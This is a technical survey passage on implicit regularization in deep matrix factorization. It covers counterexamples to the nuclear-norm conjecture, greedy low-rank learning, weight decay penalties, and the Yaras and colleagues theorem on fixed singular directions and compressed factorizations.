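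They proved that no such quasi-norm works in general. If only the diagonal entries of a 3-by-3 matrix are visible, and they are 1, 1 and 0, the measurements commute, and training from a small multiple of the identity ends at the diagonal matrix with those entries. The matrix still fits if the hidden (1,2) and (2,1) entries are both changed to a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, but its nonzero singular values change from 1 and 1 to $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Their sum is still 2, while the sum of their $p$-th powers falls for every $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p = 2/3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it falls from 2 to 1.94. The solution that training finds is therefore not even a local minimum of any of these quasi-norms. It also doesn't have the lowest possible rank, because the matrix with $\varepsilon = 1$ fits and has rank one.

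For ordinary matrix completion, Arora and colleagues compared the fit with the smallest nuclear norm with factorizations trained by gradient descent, using the random low-rank matrices from their tests of depth. When many entries were visible, both methods recovered the true matrix, so those results do not show whether the bias is towards low nuclear norm or low rank. When few were visible, the factorizations had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-norm fit, and the difference was larger at depth three than at depth two. The factorizations also had lower reconstruction error.

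They also cite an earlier result that at depth three or more, no penalty added to the loss can make gradient descent on a single matrix follow the same path as the product of the factors. That result concerns the whole path, so it does not by itself rule out a norm that describes the end point.

### A problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case with only one hidden entry:

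$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is −1 for every $x$, so the rank is always two. The product of the singular values is 1 and their difference is $|x|$. At $x=0$, both equal 1 and the effective rank is 2. At $x=10$, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. The effective rank approaches 1 only as $|x|$ grows without limit, which makes every matrix norm grow without limit too.

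Under gradient flow from a balanced start, a positive singular value never reaches zero, so the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign. If it starts positive, it stays positive, although every exact fit has a negative determinant. As the entries next to $x$ approach 1 and the entry opposite it approaches 0, a positive determinant forces $|x|$ to exceed roughly one divided by the absolute value of the opposite entry. When the loss is down to 0.0001, $|x|$ must already be about 70 or more. Every norm therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, at any depth of two or more.

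A random start has a positive determinant with probability one half, however small it is. The theorem does not cover the other half. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for depth two when the start is a multiple of the identity, and relied on experiments for all other cases.

A small change to the example makes the answer finite, but the nuclear norm still ends up far above its minimum. If the visible 0 becomes 0.01, a positive determinant forces $x$ to be at least 100 in the end, so the nuclear norm is at least 100, while the smallest nuclear norm among the exact fits is 2.

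### How training adds rank one step at a time

The conjecture concerned symmetric products with a finite limit. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted it in exactly that setting. Their example is a 4-by-4 matrix with six visible entries, shown on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ?&?&1&100\\ ?&?&100&?\\ 1&100&?&?\\ 100&?&?&? \end{pmatrix}
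\qquad
\begin{pmatrix} 100&1&1&100\\ 1&100&100&1\\ 1&100&100&1\\ 100&1&1&100 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix} 1&100&1&100\\ 100&10000&100&10000\\ 1&100&1&100\\ 100&10000&100&10000 \end{pmatrix}$$

The middle matrix is the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, and has rank two. The matrix on the right has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges to the matrix on the right.

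Near zero, the gradient with respect to the product is almost constant. Each direction in $U$ grows exponentially at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the negative gradient, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue soon becomes much larger than the others. The product is now nearly rank one, and training improves this rank-one matrix until it reaches a stationary point. If this point fits the data, training ends there, as in the 4-by-4 example. If not, the gradient there has a new strongest direction. The small component of the initialization in that direction grows, and training continues with a rank-two matrix. Li, Luo and Lyu call this procedure greedy low-rank learning.

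Their proof for the first step requires a single strongest direction at the start. For later steps, they add regularity conditions that they expect to hold in typical cases but have not proved. In tests on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the initialization shrank. When the whole target is visible, the product is nearly low-rank during the pauses between steps. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies when these low-rank periods persist despite errors in the target.

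A greedy procedure can miss the lowest rank, as the example with only diagonal entries showed. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, traced such failures to the pattern of visible entries. They call the entries connected if you can get from any one to any other by moving along shared rows and columns. At depth two, starting from small random values, training found the lowest rank for every connected pattern of a 3-by-3 matrix and missed it for the disconnected ones.

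In one disconnected example, the visible entries are 1, 3, 3 and 9 at the corners and 5 in the middle. Many rank-one matrices fit these entries, but training produces a rank-two matrix. The middle entry shares no row or column with the corners, so the training equations split into two independent systems, and the model fits each with its own rank-one piece.

Bai and colleagues proved that training does minimize the nuclear norm when every disconnected group is complete, meaning that all entries where its rows and columns cross are visible. In other disconnected patterns, training generally minimized neither the nuclear norm nor the rank. This reconciles much of the earlier evidence. Arora and colleagues' runs with 2,000 visible entries spread them at random over 100 rows and 100 columns, so the entries were almost certainly connected.

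Researchers have since looked beyond norms for a single quantity that training implicitly optimizes. *Compressive Sensing* describes numerical experiments suggesting that training favors solutions that maximize a certain geometric volume defined by the factorization.

### What depth changes about the starting scale

The nuclear norm conjecture and the theory of greedy learning both assume an initialization that shrinks to zero, but real training starts from a finite one. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) calculated how small the initialization must be for training to learn two singular values one after the other. Suppose the targets are 1.1 and 1, and the first value must reach 90% of its target before the second reaches 10%. Their bounds imply that each factor must start below about 10⁻⁵ at depth two, while 0.0046 is small enough at depth three. If the targets are 1.05 and 1, each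 factor must start below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at depth two, but 0.0023 is still small enough at depth three.

At depth two, the required initialization scale is exponentially small in the inverse of the gap between the targets, but at depth three or more it shrinks only as a power of the gap. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) found a similar change in how small the initialization must be for diagonal models to approach the smallest nuclear norm. Deeper diagonal models approach the same limit from larger, more practical initializations.

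Li, Luo and Lyu measured the benefit of depth by the size of the unwanted singular values that remain when a rank-one fit exists. If the second-strongest initial pull is 90% of the strongest, dividing the product's starting value by 10,000 reduces this remainder only about 2.5-fold at depth two, but about 10,000-fold at depth three. More than three factors bring little further improvement. Their proof for three or more factors covers identity initialization and the first step of the greedy procedure, and their experiments suggest that later steps behave the same way.

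### Weight decay does penalize a norm

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared entries of all the factors. For a given product matrix $M$ and full-width factors, the smallest possible value of half that sum is

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=M}\;\frac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_F^2 \;=\; \frac{L}{2}\sum_k \sigma_k^{2/L}.$$

Multiplying $W_l$ on the left by $I+\delta H$, for a small number $\delta$ and any matrix $H$, and $W_{l+1}$ on the right by the inverse of $I+\delta H$ leaves the product unchanged. To first order, it changes half the sum of squares by $\delta$ times the inner product of $H$ with $W_lW_l^\top - W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$. At a minimum this change must be zero for every $H$, so the factors are balanced, meaning $W_lW_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$. Each factor therefore has singular values $\sigma_k^{1/L}$ and squared norm $\sum_k\sigma_k^{2/L}$.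 Adding the $L$ equal squared norms and halving gives the formula.

Balzano and colleagues print the constant as $2/L$, but it should be $L/2$. For example, if three factors are single numbers with product 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1 or −1, and half of that sum is 3/2, not 2/3. Both constants equal 1 at depth two, where the penalty is the nuclear norm.

Deeper products penalize spread-out singular values more. Compare a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 to one with 2 and 0:

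| Depth | Penalty | Values 1 and 1 | Values 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ Σσ² | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Σσ | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 Σσ^(2/3) | 3 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 2 Σσ^(1/2) | 4 | 2.83 |

This penalty can set singular values to exactly zero, even when every entry of the target is observed. At depth two, the best solution subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value of the target and replaces negative results with zero. For example, if the target has singular values 3 and 1 and $\lambda=1$, the solution has singular values 2 and 0. Without weight decay, gradient flow from a small positive start would eventually fit both of the target's singular values.

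The formula gives the matrix that minimizes the penalized loss, regardless of algorithm, but gradient descent may not reach it. Suppose a model is the product of three equal scalar factors of size $a$, and the data loss falls at rate 1 as the product grows. Gradient descent then changes each factor at the rate $a^2-\lambda a$, so with $\lambda=0.01$, factors that start below 0.01 shrink to zero and the model learns nothing.

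The determinant argument and greedy learning, by contrast, describe training trajectories, and both depend on the initialization and on small steps. The theorem for commuting measurements shows that a particular trajectory ends at the minimum of a norm, but that norm need not be the one that weight decay penalizes. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* makes this point for diagonal models. In these models, training leads to the smallest $\sum_k\sigma_k$ at every depth $L \ge 2$ as the initialization shrinks to zero, while a penalty on the weights favors the smallest $\sum_k\sigma_k^{2/L}$.

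For example, let all the factors be diagonal, and let the diagonal entries of the product satisfy $w_1+0.4w_3=1$ and $w_2+0.4w_3=1$. If all the entries start equal and tiny, the two measurements have equal errors. The resulting gradients on $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.8, so training approaches (1, 1, 0), which has rank two. With three factors, the weight-decay penalty of that fit is 3, while the rank-one fit (0, 0, 2.5) has a penalty of 2.76. Very weak weight decay therefore gives the rank-one fit the lowest total loss, although the path from a tiny start leads to the rank-two fit.

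## In which directions do the weight matrices change during training?

When the target matrix has rank $r$ and all its entries are visible, each factor learns in at most $2r$ directions. The remaining $d-2r$ singular directions stay fixed, and each step of gradient descent multiplies all their singular values by the same number. Yaras and colleagues proved this in 2024. Their theorem describes the individual factors, unlike the 2019 speed formula, which describes the product matrix. It also makes it possible to determine before training which part of each factor will learn.

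### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns plain matrix factorization. The target $\Phi$ is a $d$-by-$d$ matrix of rank at most $r$, with $2r$ smaller than $d$. Training minimizes half the squared error, $\tfrac12\|W_L\cdots W_1-\Phi\|_F^2$, over $L$ square factors. Gradient descent takes ordinary steps with learning rate $\eta$ and, optionally, weight decay $\lambda$:

$$W_l(t+1) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_l(t) - \eta\,\nabla_{W_l}\ell(t).$$

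Each factor must start as a scaled orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a positive number $\varepsilon_l$. All $d$ of its singular values therefore equal $\varepsilon_l$. The orthogonal matrices can be random and unrelated to the target or to one another, and the scale can differ between factors.

Under these conditions, there are orthogonal matrices $U_l$ and $V_l$, with $V_{l+1}=U_l$, such that at every step $t$

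$$W_l(t) = U_l\begin{pmatrix}\widetilde W_l(t) & 0\\ 0 & \rho_l(t)\,I_{d-2r}\end{pmatrix}V_l^\top .$$

$U_l$ and $V_l$ depend only on the starting factors and the target, and they stay fixed during training. The block $\widetilde W_l$ is $2r$-by-$2r$ and starts as $\varepsilon_l$ times the identity. The rest of the factor is determined by one number, $\rho_l$, which also starts at $\varepsilon_l$.

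Gradient descent typically changes all 10,000 entries of a 100-by-100 factor when the target has rank 5. But in the coordinates that $U_l$ and $V_l$ define, all the learning happens in a 10-by-10 block. The other 90 diagonal entries share one value, and all remaining entries are zero.

### Directions that the first step leaves alone

To prove the theorem, Yaras and colleagues construct the fixed directions, beginning with the first factor. Its singular values all start equal, so its singular directions are not unique. Any unit input direction $v$ can be paired with the output direction $u = W_1(0)v/\varepsilon_1$. They can therefore choose pairs that the gradient does not change.

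At the start, the gradient for the first factor is

$$\Big(\prod_{k\ge 2}\varepsilon_k^2\Big)W_1(0) \;-\; \Psi, \qquad \Psi = \big(W_L(0)\cdots W_2(0)\big)^\top\Phi .$$

The term with $W_1(0)$ only rescales the factor, so it doesn't change the singular directions, and it is tiny when the scales are small. The matrix $\Psi$ has rank at most $r$ because $\Phi$ does. The first gradient is therefore a $d$-by-$d$ matrix of rank about $r$.

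The pair $(u,v)$ survives the step if $\Psi v=0$ and $\Psi^\top u=0$. The inputs $v$ that meet the first condition form a subspace of dimension at least $d-r$, and so do the outputs $u$ that meet the second. Because $W_1(0)$ matches each of these outputs with one input, the second condition also gives a subspace of inputs of dimension at least $d-r$. The two input subspaces lie in a $d$-dimensional space, so they overlap in at least $d-2r$ dimensions. Each $v$ in the overlap and its matching $u$ form a pair that meets both conditions.

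The requirement $\Psi v=0$ means that the target ignores the input $v$, because the starting factors are invertible and so $\Psi v=0$ exactly when $\Phi v=0$. Similarly, $\Psi^\top u=0$ exactly when the untrained product sends $v$ to an output orthogonal to every output of the target. The only useful change training can make for such an input is to shrink its output.

### Why the count is 2r and not r

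A target of rank one has one input direction and one output direction, so one might expect a single direction in each factor to change. Suppose that $d=3$, that there are two factors, each starting at 0.1 times the identity, and that the target sends the first coordinate direction to the second with strength 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step turns both factors into

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0999&0&0\\0.01&0.0999&0\\0&0&0.0999\end{pmatrix}.$$

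The top-left block now has singular values of about 0.105 and 0.095, so one has grown and the other has shrunk. At the start, the factor mapped each of the first two directions to a multiple of itself. Learning to map the first direction to the second changes how the factor acts on both. Only the third direction, which the target doesn't use as an input or output, is unchanged apart from a slight shrinkage.

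If the target instead sends the first direction to itself, the step changes only the top-left entry, to 0.1099, and two directions stay fixed. The count drops to $r$ whenever the starting product already maps the target's input directions onto its output directions. The special start that Saxe and colleagues studied has this property, but a random rotation almost never does, so its count is the full $2r$.

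### Why no later step disturbs them

The fixed directions of one factor determine those of the next. The output direction $u_1$ of the first factor is the input direction $v_2$ of the second, whose output direction is $u_2 = W_2(0)v_2/\varepsilon_2$, and so on up to $u_L$. In each chain, the target maps the first input direction to zero, $\Phi v_1=0$, and the last output direction is orthogonal to every output of the target, $\Phi^\top u_L=0$.

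The rest is induction on the number of steps. Suppose that after $t$ steps every factor still takes $v_l$ to $\rho_l u_l$, and its transpose takes $u_l$ back to $\rho_l v_l$. Applied to $v_l$, the gradient for factor $l$ is

$$(W_L\cdots W_{l+1})^\top\,(W_L\cdots W_1-\Phi)\,(W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^\top\, v_l .$$

Reading from the right, the transposed lower factors carry $v_l$ back to $v_1$ and multiply it by $\rho_1\cdots\rho_{l-1}$. The target sends $v_1$ to zero. The product sends it to $u_L$, multiplied by all the $\rho$'s. Finally, the transposed upper factors carry $u_L$ back to $u_l$ and multiply by $\rho_{l+1}\cdots\rho_L$. The result is a multiple of $u_l$, so the step gives

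$$W_l(t+1)\,v_l = \rho_l(t)\Big(1-\eta\lambda-\eta\prod_{k\neq l}\rho_k(t)^2\Big)u_l .$$

The same calculation for the transposed factor uses $\Phi^\top u_L=0$ and gives the same multiplier. The assumption therefore holds after $t+1$ steps and, by induction, after any number of steps. The factor also maps inputs orthogonal to the fixed input directions to outputs orthogonal to the fixed output directions, so the rest of the factor forms a separate $2r$-by-$2r$ block.

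This argument holds for any learning rate, whether or not training converges. It does not determine what happens inside the block, where singular directions can rotate and singular values can grow or shrink.

### How large the unused part remains

The multiplier in the last equation gives a recursion for the shared singular value:

$$\rho_l(t+1)=\rho_l(t)\Big(1-\eta\lambda-\eta\prod_{k\neq l}\rho_k(t)^2\Big),\qquad \rho_l(0)=\varepsilon_l .$$

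The target does not appear in it. If all factors start at the same scale $\varepsilon\le1$ and the learning rate is at most $1/(\lambda+\varepsilon)$, Yaras and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon\,\big(1-\eta(\lambda+\varepsilon)\big)^t \;\le\; \rho(t) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t .$$

The lower bound is looser than necessary. Because $\rho$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$, one can replace $\lambda+\varepsilon$ with $\lambda+\varepsilon^{2(L-1)}$, which tightens the bound considerably when the initialization is small.

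With three factors, $\varepsilon=0.001$, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, each step multiplies $\rho$ by $1-10^{-13}$, so 10,000 steps reduce it by about one part in a billion. The published bound guarantees only that $\rho$ stays above 0.00037. The unused part of each factor therefore never disappears. It keeps $d-2r$ singular values of almost exactly 0.001, which are small because they were initialized that way.

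With weight decay of 0.01, each step multiplies $\rho$ by about 0.999, so $\rho$ falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. The low rank then no longer depends on a small initialization, since $\rho$ tends to zero from any initial scale that the bound covers.

But weight decay also acts on the directions needed to fit the target, and can shrink them to zero if they start too small. Starting at 0.001, a pattern grows only if its singular value in the target is above 10, even if its directions already match those of the factors. Weaker patterns would shrink along with the unused directions. Starting at 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 0.1, and $\rho$ still falls about 22,000-fold.

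Yaras and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a random 30-by-30 target of rank 3, three factors and no weight decay. They track the singular values of the first factor and the angle between each singular direction and its starting position. As the theorem predicts, 24 singular values stay equal to one another and their directions do not turn, while the other six can change.

In this run $\varepsilon=1$, and $\rho$ has to fall because the product must approach a target that is zero in the unused directions. For small steps, the recursion gives approximately $\rho=(1+4\eta t)^{-1/4}$, which is 0.40 when $\eta t=10$ and 0.22 when $\eta t=100$. The 24 singular values therefore shrink but stay equal to one another. The run supports the claim about fixed directions, but because $\varepsilon$ is not small, it does not test the claim that a small start keeps the factors close to low rank. Balzano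 and colleagues use the approximation $\rho\approx\varepsilon(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ and describe it as more accurate at greater depth. That is true for small $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon=1$ without weight decay the formula gives $\rho=1$ at every step.

### What a third factor adds

The proof also holds for two factors, the case Balzano and colleagues work through, and for a single matrix. With a single matrix, the recursion has no other factors, so the empty product equals 1 and each step multiplies $\rho$ by $1-\eta-\eta\lambda$. The unused part disappears quickly from any starting scale. The fixed directions therefore come from the low-rank target and the orthogonal start, not from depth.

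With more factors, less of the unused part remains in the product. If each factor keeps singular values of about 0.001 in the unused directions, the product of two factors has singular values of about $10^{-6}$ there, and the product of three has about $10^{-9}$. As in the matrix completion experiments, part of this advantage comes from a smaller starting product, since two factors that start at about 0.00003 also leave about $10^{-9}$.

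Depth has a separate effect inside the $2r$-by-$2r$ block, where it changes how fast the singular values grow. Fitting the target requires only $r$ of these values, and the theorem does not give the growth rate of any of them. The speed law gives these rates for balanced factors, and adding a third factor strengthens the low-rank bias through them.

### How it compares with the 2019 theory

| | Arora and colleagues, 2019 | Yaras and colleagues, 2024 |
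|---|---|---|
| Object | The product matrix | Each factor |
| Steps | Infinitely small | Ordinary steps of any size |
| Start | Balanced factors | Scaled orthogonal factors |
| Loss | Any analytic function of the product | Squared error with every entry visible |
| Weight decay | Not included | Included |
| Result | The speed of each singular value | The directions that never turn |

Neither theory is a special case of the other. Yaras and colleagues stress that they do not need a balanced start, because the scales of the factors can differ. If the scales are equal, a scaled orthogonal start is balanced, since $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ and $W_lW_l^\top$ both equal $\varepsilon^2 I$. The orthogonal start is stricter about singular values, because all those of a factor must start equal, whereas balanced factors can start with any singular values as long as they share them.

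Starting the factors at unequal scales leaves the fixed directions intact but can weaken the low-rank bias among the directions that learn. If two factors are single numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, their product grows at a rate of $a_1^2+a_2^2$ times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the product. If both start at about 0.032, the product is 0.001 and the multiplier is 0.002. If they start at 1 and 0.001, the product is the same but the multiplier is about 1, as it would be for a single matrix. Small singular values then grow about as fast as large ones. Simulations in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) also suggest that the low-rank bias occurs only when the factors start nearly balanced.

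Random Gaussian entries, a common way to start training, do not meet the theorem's condition. The proof depends on a free choice of singular directions, which a large square Gaussian matrix does not allow because its singular values range from near zero to twice their root-mean-square size. Balzano and colleagues describe a wide Gaussian matrix as approximately scaled orthogonal. Any two of its rows are nearly perpendicular, but that does not make a square matrix approximately orthogonal. Yaras and colleagues believe the result could extend to any small initialization, but they have not proved it.

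The analysis of ordinary gradient descent steps is an advance over gradient flow, although *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) had already studied the low-rank bias of gradient descent. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied learning rates above $2/(L\sigma^{2-2/L})$, where $L$ is the number of factors and $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the target. For two factors and $\sigma = 5$, this limit is 0.2. Above it, training can keep oscillating around a solution instead of settling. They proved that, in the simplest such pattern, the oscillations stay inside a small subspace whose dimension depends on the learning rate.

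Small steps leave the differences between the factors' squared singular values nearly unchanged, but Ghosh and colleagues showed that these differences shrink to zero when the learning rate is moderately above the limit and the initial weights are small enough. Large steps can therefore make the assumption of balance more accurate, even though the theory that relies on it describes infinitely small steps.

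In practice, the most restrictive condition is that every entry of $\Phi$ must be visible. In the proof, the target contributes nothing along the fixed directions because $\Phi$ has low rank. In matrix completion, the data enter through a masked version of $\Phi$ with zeros in place of the hidden entries, which usually has a much higher rank. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one, but replacing the 4 with a zero raises the rank to two. The directions in which the factors learn can then drift during training.

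### The 2023 "law of parsimony"

*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first proved a more restricted form of the theorem, for linear networks whose factors all start at the same scale. It assumed whitened inputs, much as Saxe and colleagues had done, so $\Phi$ is replaced by the matrix $YX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and their labels. A workshop version from the same year, *Invariant Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Matrix Factorizations*, also by Yaras, Wang and colleagues, allowed each factor its own scale.

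The 2023 paper also covers networks with few outputs, such as classifiers. With $K$ outputs, every factor except the last has at least $d-2K$ fixed directions. A linear network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of the same width and 10 outputs would learn in at most 20 directions per layer, leaving at least 764 fixed. The number $2K$ comes from the $K$ input directions that the labels depend on and the $K$ that the untrained network passes through to its output. For an input direction outside both sets, the output and the target are both zero, so there is no error and the gradient is exactly zero. Only weight decay changes $\rho$, which exactly equals $\varepsilon(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) extends this case to two-layer networks with smooth nonlinear activations, where the $d-2K$ directions do move,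 but only by a bounded amount at each step.

Yaras and colleagues used the 2023 theorem to explain how a trained linear classifier separates its classes layer by layer. They measured the ratio of the spread within each class to the spread between the class averages. Differences within a class lie largely in the unused directions, which each layer multiplies by only $\varepsilon$, while differences between classes pass through the directions that training has changed. They proved that, under further conditions including orthogonal inputs, an exact fit to the labels and nearly balanced factors, each layer before the last multiplies the ratio by at most $2(\sqrt K+1)\varepsilon^2$ for $K$ classes. With five classes and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each of these layers reduces the ratio at least 1,500-fold.

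The experiments used five classes but a much larger scale, $\varepsilon=0.5$. At that scale the bound is about 1.6, so it does not guarantee any reduction. The measured ratio still fell by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer in networks of 6, 8 and 10 layers.

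## Can a small factorization reproduce the training of a large one?

A small factorization can closely reproduce the training of a large one if every entry of the target is observed and the factors start small. Training then changes each $d$-by-$d$ factor only inside a $2r$-by-$2r$ block, so gradient descent on the blocks alone produces almost the same product matrix. Yaras and colleagues find the blocks from a single gradient computed before training begins. If entries are missing, that gradient gives slightly wrong directions, and training the small factorization has to correct them.

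### Building the small model

1. Draw the full-width factors, each an orthogonal matrix times its scale $\varepsilon_l$, and compute $G_1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first factor.
2. Find the input directions $v$ for which $G_1v=0$ and $G_1^\top W_1(0)\,v=0$. Training will never use them, and there are at least $d-2r$.
3. Choose $2r$ perpendicular unit directions that are also perpendicular to $d-2r$ of these unused ones. They form the columns of a $d$-by-$2r$ matrix $V$.
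4. Carry them through the starting factors to get the matching output directions, $U = W_L(0)\cdots W_1(0)\,V/(\varepsilon_1\cdots\varepsilon_L)$.
5. Keep $U$ and $V$ fixed, and train only the blocks $\widetilde W_l$ in the product $U\,\widetilde W_L\cdots\widetilde W_1\,V^\top$. Each block is $2r$-by-$2r$ and starts at $\varepsilon_l$ times the identity.

The gradient also contains a tiny multiple of $W_1(0)$, which the procedure ignores. With three factors, a scale of 0.001 and target singular values near 1, this term is about a billionth the size of the rest of the gradient.

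The $2r$ directions in $V$ are normally the $r$ inputs that the target responds to and the $r$ inputs that the untrained product maps to the target's outputs. In the earlier 3-by-3 example, two factors start at 0.1 times the identity, and the target maps the first coordinate direction to the second. Apart from the ignored term, the first gradient has a single nonzero entry, −0.1, in the second row and first column. The third direction meets both conditions in step 2, so the procedure drops it and trains two 2-by-2 blocks, which have 8 parameters instead of 18.

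### How closely the two models agree

The small blocks equal the corresponding blocks of the large factors at every step. Both start at $\varepsilon_l$ times the identity. The unused part of the large product is perpendicular to $U$ and $V$, so it contributes nothing to the gradient inside the blocks. If the blocks are equal at one step, they therefore receive the same gradient and are equal at the next.

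The only difference between the two products is the unused part that the small model leaves out. It has $m=d-2r$ singular values, all equal to $\rho_1\cdots\rho_L$, where $\rho_l$ is the shared singular value of the unused directions in factor $l$. Since $\rho_l$ does not rise above its starting value at ordinary learning rates,

$$\big\|\,W_L\cdots W_1 - U\,\widetilde W_L\cdots\widetilde W_1V^\top\big\|_F^2 \;\le\; m\prod_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l^2 .$$

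The bound doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the error never accumulates.

With $d=1000$, $r=5$, three factors and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the full-width model has 3 × 1000² = 3,000,000 trainable parameters and the small one has 3 × 10² = 300. The squared difference between their products is at most 990 × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁵. In a run with these settings, Yaras and colleagues found that the two products followed nearly identical paths and that the small model took much less time to train.

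The bound is useful only when the initialization scale $\varepsilon$ is small. It is about 0.001 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but 990 at $\varepsilon=1$. When $\varepsilon<1$, adding factors also tightens the bound, because each one multiplies it by another $\varepsilon^2$.

The figure of 300 excludes the 20,000 fixed numbers in $U$ and $V$, which the model must also store, and the setup, which handles the full-width factors once. Yaras and colleagues put the setup at order $d^3$ operations, the same order as one step of full-width training, but it can take as much arithmetic as several steps. Xu and colleagues adapted the procedure to nonlinear classifiers, and in one of their comparisons the setup took as much arithmetic as about 12 ordinary training steps. Each later step then needed about a thirtieth of the usual arithmetic.

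There is also little reason to train when the whole target is observed, because a singular value decomposition of the target gives the answer directly, again in on the order of $d^3$ operations. This case shows that compression can work, but the practical gain has to come from problems in which the target is only partly observed.

### Why start from a wide factorization?

A simpler way to get a small model is to multiply narrow random matrices. Yaras and colleagues compared widths on matrix completion, using a 100-by-100 target of rank 5 with 30% of its entries observed. With two factors, the recovery error grew once the width exceeded the true rank, because the model overfitted the observed entries. Deeper factorizations did not have this problem. Greater width also reduced the number of iterations needed to reach an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

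Width probably helps because a narrow random factor transmits only a small part of any given direction. Suppose the first factor has $w$ perpendicular rows of length $\varepsilon$. It shrinks a typical unit vector to length $\varepsilon\sqrt{w/d}$, compared with $\varepsilon$ at full width. For $w=10$ and $d=1000$, this is a tenth of the full-width length, and the last factor causes the same reduction on the output side. In a three-factor model, the middle factor's first gradient is then only about a hundredth of its full-width size. Growth from near zero is already slow at depth three, so a smaller initial gradient adds many iterations. The compressed model is just as narrow, but its ten directions include those that the target uses, so it avoids this loss.

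Extra width can also slow training down. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, studied two-factor models that recover a low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. For symmetric products $XX^\top$ whose width equals the true rank, the error falls exponentially. They proved that if the width is any larger, the squared error eventually falls no faster than $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

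The extra directions cause the delay because they have to shrink to zero. If $x$ is an unneeded scalar factor and $s=x^2$ is its contribution to the product, gradient flow gives $ds/dt=-4s^2$, so $s$ eventually falls only as $1/(4t)$. Xiong and colleagues proved that using two separate factors instead of $XX^\top$ restores exponential convergence, but at a rate proportional to the square of the initialization scale. A smaller initialization, which strengthens the low-rank bias, therefore slows this last phase.

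The two findings are compatible because width can shorten the initial period of slow growth even if it lengthens the final approach to the solution. Xiong and colleagues analyzed that final approach, as the error goes to zero. Yaras and colleagues counted all the iterations from a tiny initialization to a fixed error, including the slow initial period.

### Missing entries tilt the first gradient

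In matrix completion, the first gradient depends on the masked target. In the earlier example, hiding the 4 turned the rank-one matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) into one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). The true singular direction is (1, 2), but the strongest singular direction of the masked matrix is about (1, 0.78), which is 25 degrees away. A rank-one model that is fixed to the wrong direction on both sides can only produce multiples of

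$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.78\\0.78&0.61\end{pmatrix}.$$

It can't even fit the visible entries, since the second entry in the top row should be twice the first.

In a large matrix, the errors from many hidden entries partly cancel, so the tilt is smaller. For example, if a 1000-by-1000 target is the product of two random Gaussian matrices of width 5 and 20% of its entries are visible, we roughly calculate a tilt of about ten degrees. With $U$ and $V$ fixed, no choice of inner blocks could then bring the relative error much below 0.2.

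Yaras and colleagues observed this failure at the same size, rank and share of visible entries, using three factors and $\varepsilon=0.001$. When they kept the outer matrices fixed, the compressed model's path diverged from the full-width model's.

Their fix is to train the outer matrices $U$ and $V$ as well, but more slowly. The inner blocks use the learning rate $\eta$, and the outer matrices use a "discrepant" rate $\gamma\eta$, with $\gamma=0.01$ here. The initial directions are roughly right, so the outer matrices need only a gradual correction while the blocks do most of the learning. With this change, the compressed model eventually followed the same path as the full-width model. No theorem guarantees this, because the exact match between the blocks relied on a fully observed target and fixed outer matrices. Yaras and colleagues recommend a small $\gamma$, tuned to the problem.

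Training the outer matrices gives up some of the saving in parameters, as these counts for $d=1000$, $r=5$ and three factors show:

| Model | Trained parameters | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full width | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| Compressed, outer matrices fixed | 300 | 20,000 |
| Compressed, outer matrices trained slowly | 20,300 | 0 |
| Narrow random factors of width 10 | 20,100 | 0 |

The repaired model converged about 5 times faster than the full-width one in wall time, although it had about 150 times fewer trainable parameters. Yaras and colleagues estimate the work per step at order $(L+d)r^2$ multiplications, but this leaves out comparing the product with the visible entries. Computing the product at each of the 200,000 visible entries takes 10 multiplications at this width, so the comparison needs about 2 million.

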